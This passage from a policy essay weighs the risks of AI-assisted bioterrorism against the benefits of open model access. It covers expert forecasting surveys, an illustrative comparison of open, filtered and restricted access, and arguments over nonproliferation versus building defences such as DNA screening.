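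The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting LLM-enabled biorisk and the efficacy of safeguards* summarises a 2025 survey of 46 experts in biology and biosecurity and 22 top general forecasters. The median expert put the risk of a human-caused epidemic that kills more than 100,000 people at 0.3% a year. This estimate rose to 1.5% if AI matched a top team of virologists on the Virology Capabilities Test.

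Most participants didn't expect AI to do this until after 2030, but the institute and SecureBio found that OpenAI's o3 had already done it by April 2025. Taken literally, the experts' answers therefore implied a risk of 1.5%.

A later survey casts doubt on that reading. In *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, Parry, Williams and colleagues asked 77 forecasters and experts a similar question after o3 had passed the test, and the median answer was still 0.3%. The two surveys used separate samples, and the second also counted outbreaks that caused $1 trillion in damage. Perhaps respondents hadn't heard about o3's result, or perhaps a high test score seems less alarming once it has happened and no epidemic has followed.

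The middle half of the answers in the second survey ran from 0.005% to 1%, a 200-fold range. When respondents learned the result of Active Site's trial, the median fell to 0.2%. Asked to suppose that a repeat of the trial found that 25% of novices succeeded with AI and 5% without it, they gave a median estimate of 0.7%. The forecasters thus treat laboratory trials as useful evidence but don't expect even a fivefold effect on novices to raise the overall risk fivefold.

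Experts in the 2025 survey also estimated how much safeguards would reduce the risk, in a different scenario from the one that produced the 1.5%. Their median estimate was 1.25% if AI enabled half of non-experts to make an influenza virus. It fell to 0.4% if the most capable models had to stay closed and be protected against people bypassing their safeguards, and if the law required DNA sellers to screen customers and orders. By these estimates, the measures together would remove about nine-tenths of the risk that AI had added.

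Neither condition holds in December 2026, since anyone can download a capable model and US screening rules don't cover every buyer. The 0.4% estimate is for a complete set of safeguards, and today's partial set should achieve less.

### An illustrative comparison of three policies

The following example compares three policies for a powerful new model over one year. All the numbers are invented except the starting figure for misuse, Righetti's 12,000 added deaths. The benefits are the lives the new model would save beyond those older models already save.

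- **Benefits:** Ordinary medical advice to the public would save 18,000 lives a year, and help with biological research would save 6,000.
- **Open to all:** Everyone gets the full model at once. Nobody loses any benefit, and misuse adds 12,000 deaths.
- **Filtered, with trusted access:** The filter costs the public 1% of the benefit of ordinary advice, or 180 lives. Scientists wait two months for approval, which costs 1,000 lives. The safeguards prevent 75% of the added deaths from misuse, leaving 3,000.
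- **Restricted to a few:** The public waits the whole year, which costs 18,000 lives. The few approved groups achieve half of the research benefit, so 3,000 more lives are lost. The restriction prevents 95% of the added deaths from misuse, leaving 600.

Restrictions and misuse together lead to 12,000 deaths under open access, 4,180 under the filter and 21,600 if only a few users have access to the model. The filter has by far the lowest total, but these assumptions favour it. The table shows the total deaths under each policy when one assumption is changed at a time.

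| Assumption changed | Open to all | Filtered, with trusted access | Restricted to a few |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 12,000 | **4,180** | 21,600 |
| Misuse would add 1,000 deaths | **1,000** | 1,430 | 21,050 |
| Misuse would add 300,000 deaths | 300,000 | 76,180 | **36,000** |
| Filter and vetting prevent only 25% | 12,000 | **10,180** | 21,600 |
| Research benefit is ten times larger | **12,000** | 13,180 | 48,600 |
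| Ordinary advice saves nobody | 12,000 | 4,000 | **3,600** |
| Attackers switch to an equally good open model after three months | 12,000 | **10,930** | 30,150 |

The choice of policy depends most on the number of deaths from misuse, which is so uncertain that any of the three policies could be best. With the other assumptions fixed, the filter is best if misuse would add between about 1,600 and 99,000 deaths a year. Open access is better below that range, and restricting the model to a few users is better above it. Righetti's 90% range for total deaths when AI crosses both thresholds extends beyond both limits.

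The filter would be worthwhile even if it prevented only about a tenth of the added deaths, as long as it rarely affected ordinary users and scientists waited only two months for approval. Delays to research could matter much more than the filter's quality. If AI is about to transform drug development, a two-month wait could cause more deaths than the filter prevents, so approving scientists quickly may be more valuable than making the filter slightly more accurate.

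Restricting the whole model performs poorly because it takes ordinary advice away from everyone to stop a few people from misusing biology. It is the best policy only when misuse is extremely deadly or the public gains almost nothing from the model. The example also leaves out a further argument against this policy, which is the danger of giving a few people much better advice than everyone else.

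In the last row, only attackers switch to the open model, while everyone else keeps using the restricted one. The filter is still better than open access, but its advantage falls from 7,820 lives to 1,070. If patients and scientists switched too, they would lose less from the filter, but it would still protect people for only three months.

### Why averages are a poor guide to rare catastrophes

In the example, the average of 12,000 deaths a year comes from rare epidemics that could each kill millions, rather than from a steady toll like that of a common disease. There would probably be no epidemic in most decades, whereas people would benefit from access every year.

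The yearly risk of an epidemic is very hard to estimate from experience. If it is 0.15%, the chance of getting through a decade without an epidemic is 98.5%. If it is 1.05%, the chance is still about 90%. Ten years without an epidemic would therefore be weak evidence about which estimate was right, but politicians and companies would probably take them as a reason to relax the safeguards.

The average also depends heavily on the worst epidemics. Most of the sources Righetti compared imply an average of 1 million to 4.5 million deaths per epidemic. Without epidemics that kill more than 100 million people, the average falls to between 0.4 million and 1.1 million. Much of the expected harm therefore comes from events for which there is almost no evidence.

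Righetti's headline figures don't fully reflect this. If an epidemic has a 1.05% chance each year and kills 2.5 million people, multiplying the two gives about 26,000 deaths a year, not his 14,000. His model runs many simulations with different values for each number and appears to report the median result. The average is higher because a few simulations produce enormous death tolls. Someone who wants to minimise average deaths should use a figure closer to 26,000.

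It can also be reasonable to give up more than the average loss to avoid a disaster. People insure their houses even though insurers charge more than they expect to pay out, because losing a house would ruin most families. A society might similarly accept slower research to avoid a small risk of an epidemic it couldn't recover from.

Taken too far, an argument from the worst possible catastrophe would justify almost any restriction, since one can always imagine a worse one. The same reasoning applies to the benefits of access, because a biologist with better tools might develop a vaccine that stops a natural pandemic. A calculation that includes the worst attack but omits such a vaccine will favour restriction.

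### Withholding for as long as possible

Some people who accept that AI could help cause a catastrophe want to indefinitely prevent dangerous abilities from spreading. Toner summarises their plan in *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse*. Governments would track advanced computer chips, companies would stop anyone from stealing or publishing the weights of dangerous models, and safeguards would limit what users could do with them. The case for this plan is strongest when no defence against an ability could be ready in time.

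The plan assumes that control can keep up with falling costs. Toner points out that the best models keep getting more expensive to train, while matching a given level of ability quickly gets cheaper. A terrorist needs only a fixed level of help, so governments would have to watch more and more people with ever cheaper computers. She compares this to a world in which a nuclear bomb needed less uranium every year, until anyone with a large plot of land came under suspicion.

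In *The Economics of AI Counterproliferation*, Sytsma (2026) uses an economic model in which people acquire an ability when its value to them exceeds its cost. As the cost falls, more people want the ability, so controls can weaken even if the policy stays the same. Export controls and similar measures delay its spread but may not contain it permanently. In *Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI*, Bernardi, Mukobi and colleagues (2024) argue that restricting the spread of AI becomes less feasible as the number of developers grows.

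Indefinite withholding would also need the cooperation of China, where most of the leading open models come from.

### Using the delay to build defences

Toner proposes instead to treat the delay as an "adaptation buffer", the limited time between learning what attackers will soon be able to do with AI and that ability becoming widely available. Governments and companies would use this time to build defences such as DNA screening, better outbreak monitoring and faster vaccine production. Toner supports limited restrictions to lengthen the buffer and earlier testing to start it sooner.

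In 2025 Toner thought the buffer had already begun for models that help novices make known pathogens. Open models now follow closed ones within months, so defences that take years to build can't be ready in time if work starts only when a company releases a dangerous model.

Toner accepts that the buffer may be too short, especially if AI advances very quickly and several new threats arrive at once. She still thinks preparing is better than relying on access controls. In practice, her position is close to that of many people who favour withholding, because she finds they often want a delay of only a year or two. They disagree mainly about what should happen when the delay ends.

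### Keeping access open and guarding the physical steps

The computer scientists Kapoor and Narayanan want governments to focus on what an attacker needs besides advice. In the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention* (2026), they recommend screening DNA orders, tracking dangerous materials and having trusted experts look for gaps. They object to broad restrictions on models because these burden companies and ordinary users for what a few criminals might do. They also think governments would have to keep tightening the restrictions as models became cheaper. They accept that short delays can help defenders.

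Their main precedent is computer security. Programs that find software flaws far faster than any person have been freely available for years, and defenders have used them to make software safer. They admit that attackers had the advantage for a while in the early days of the internet. A similar period in biology could be much worse, because nobody can undo the deaths in an epidemic.

Guarding only the physical steps assumes that those steps remain difficult and visible, and that AI doesn't help people get past the checks. It also relies on governments to put protections in place, which Kapoor and Narayanan consider a serious problem in the United States. A Belfer Center assessment finds that outbreak detection, for example, is still too reactive.

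In the illustrative comparison, the value of filtering depends on how well those checks work. Suppose they prevented 75% of the 12,000 added deaths while barely affecting legitimate users. Misuse would then add 3,000 deaths, and a filter that prevented 75% of those would save 2,250 lives but cause the loss of 1,180 others. If the physical checks prevented 95%, the same filter would save only 450 lives, so it would do more harm than good. The filter's benefit and harm are equal when the physical checks prevent about 87%. A developer could therefore relax its filter as the physical checks improved, but it would first need to know how many attempts they stop.
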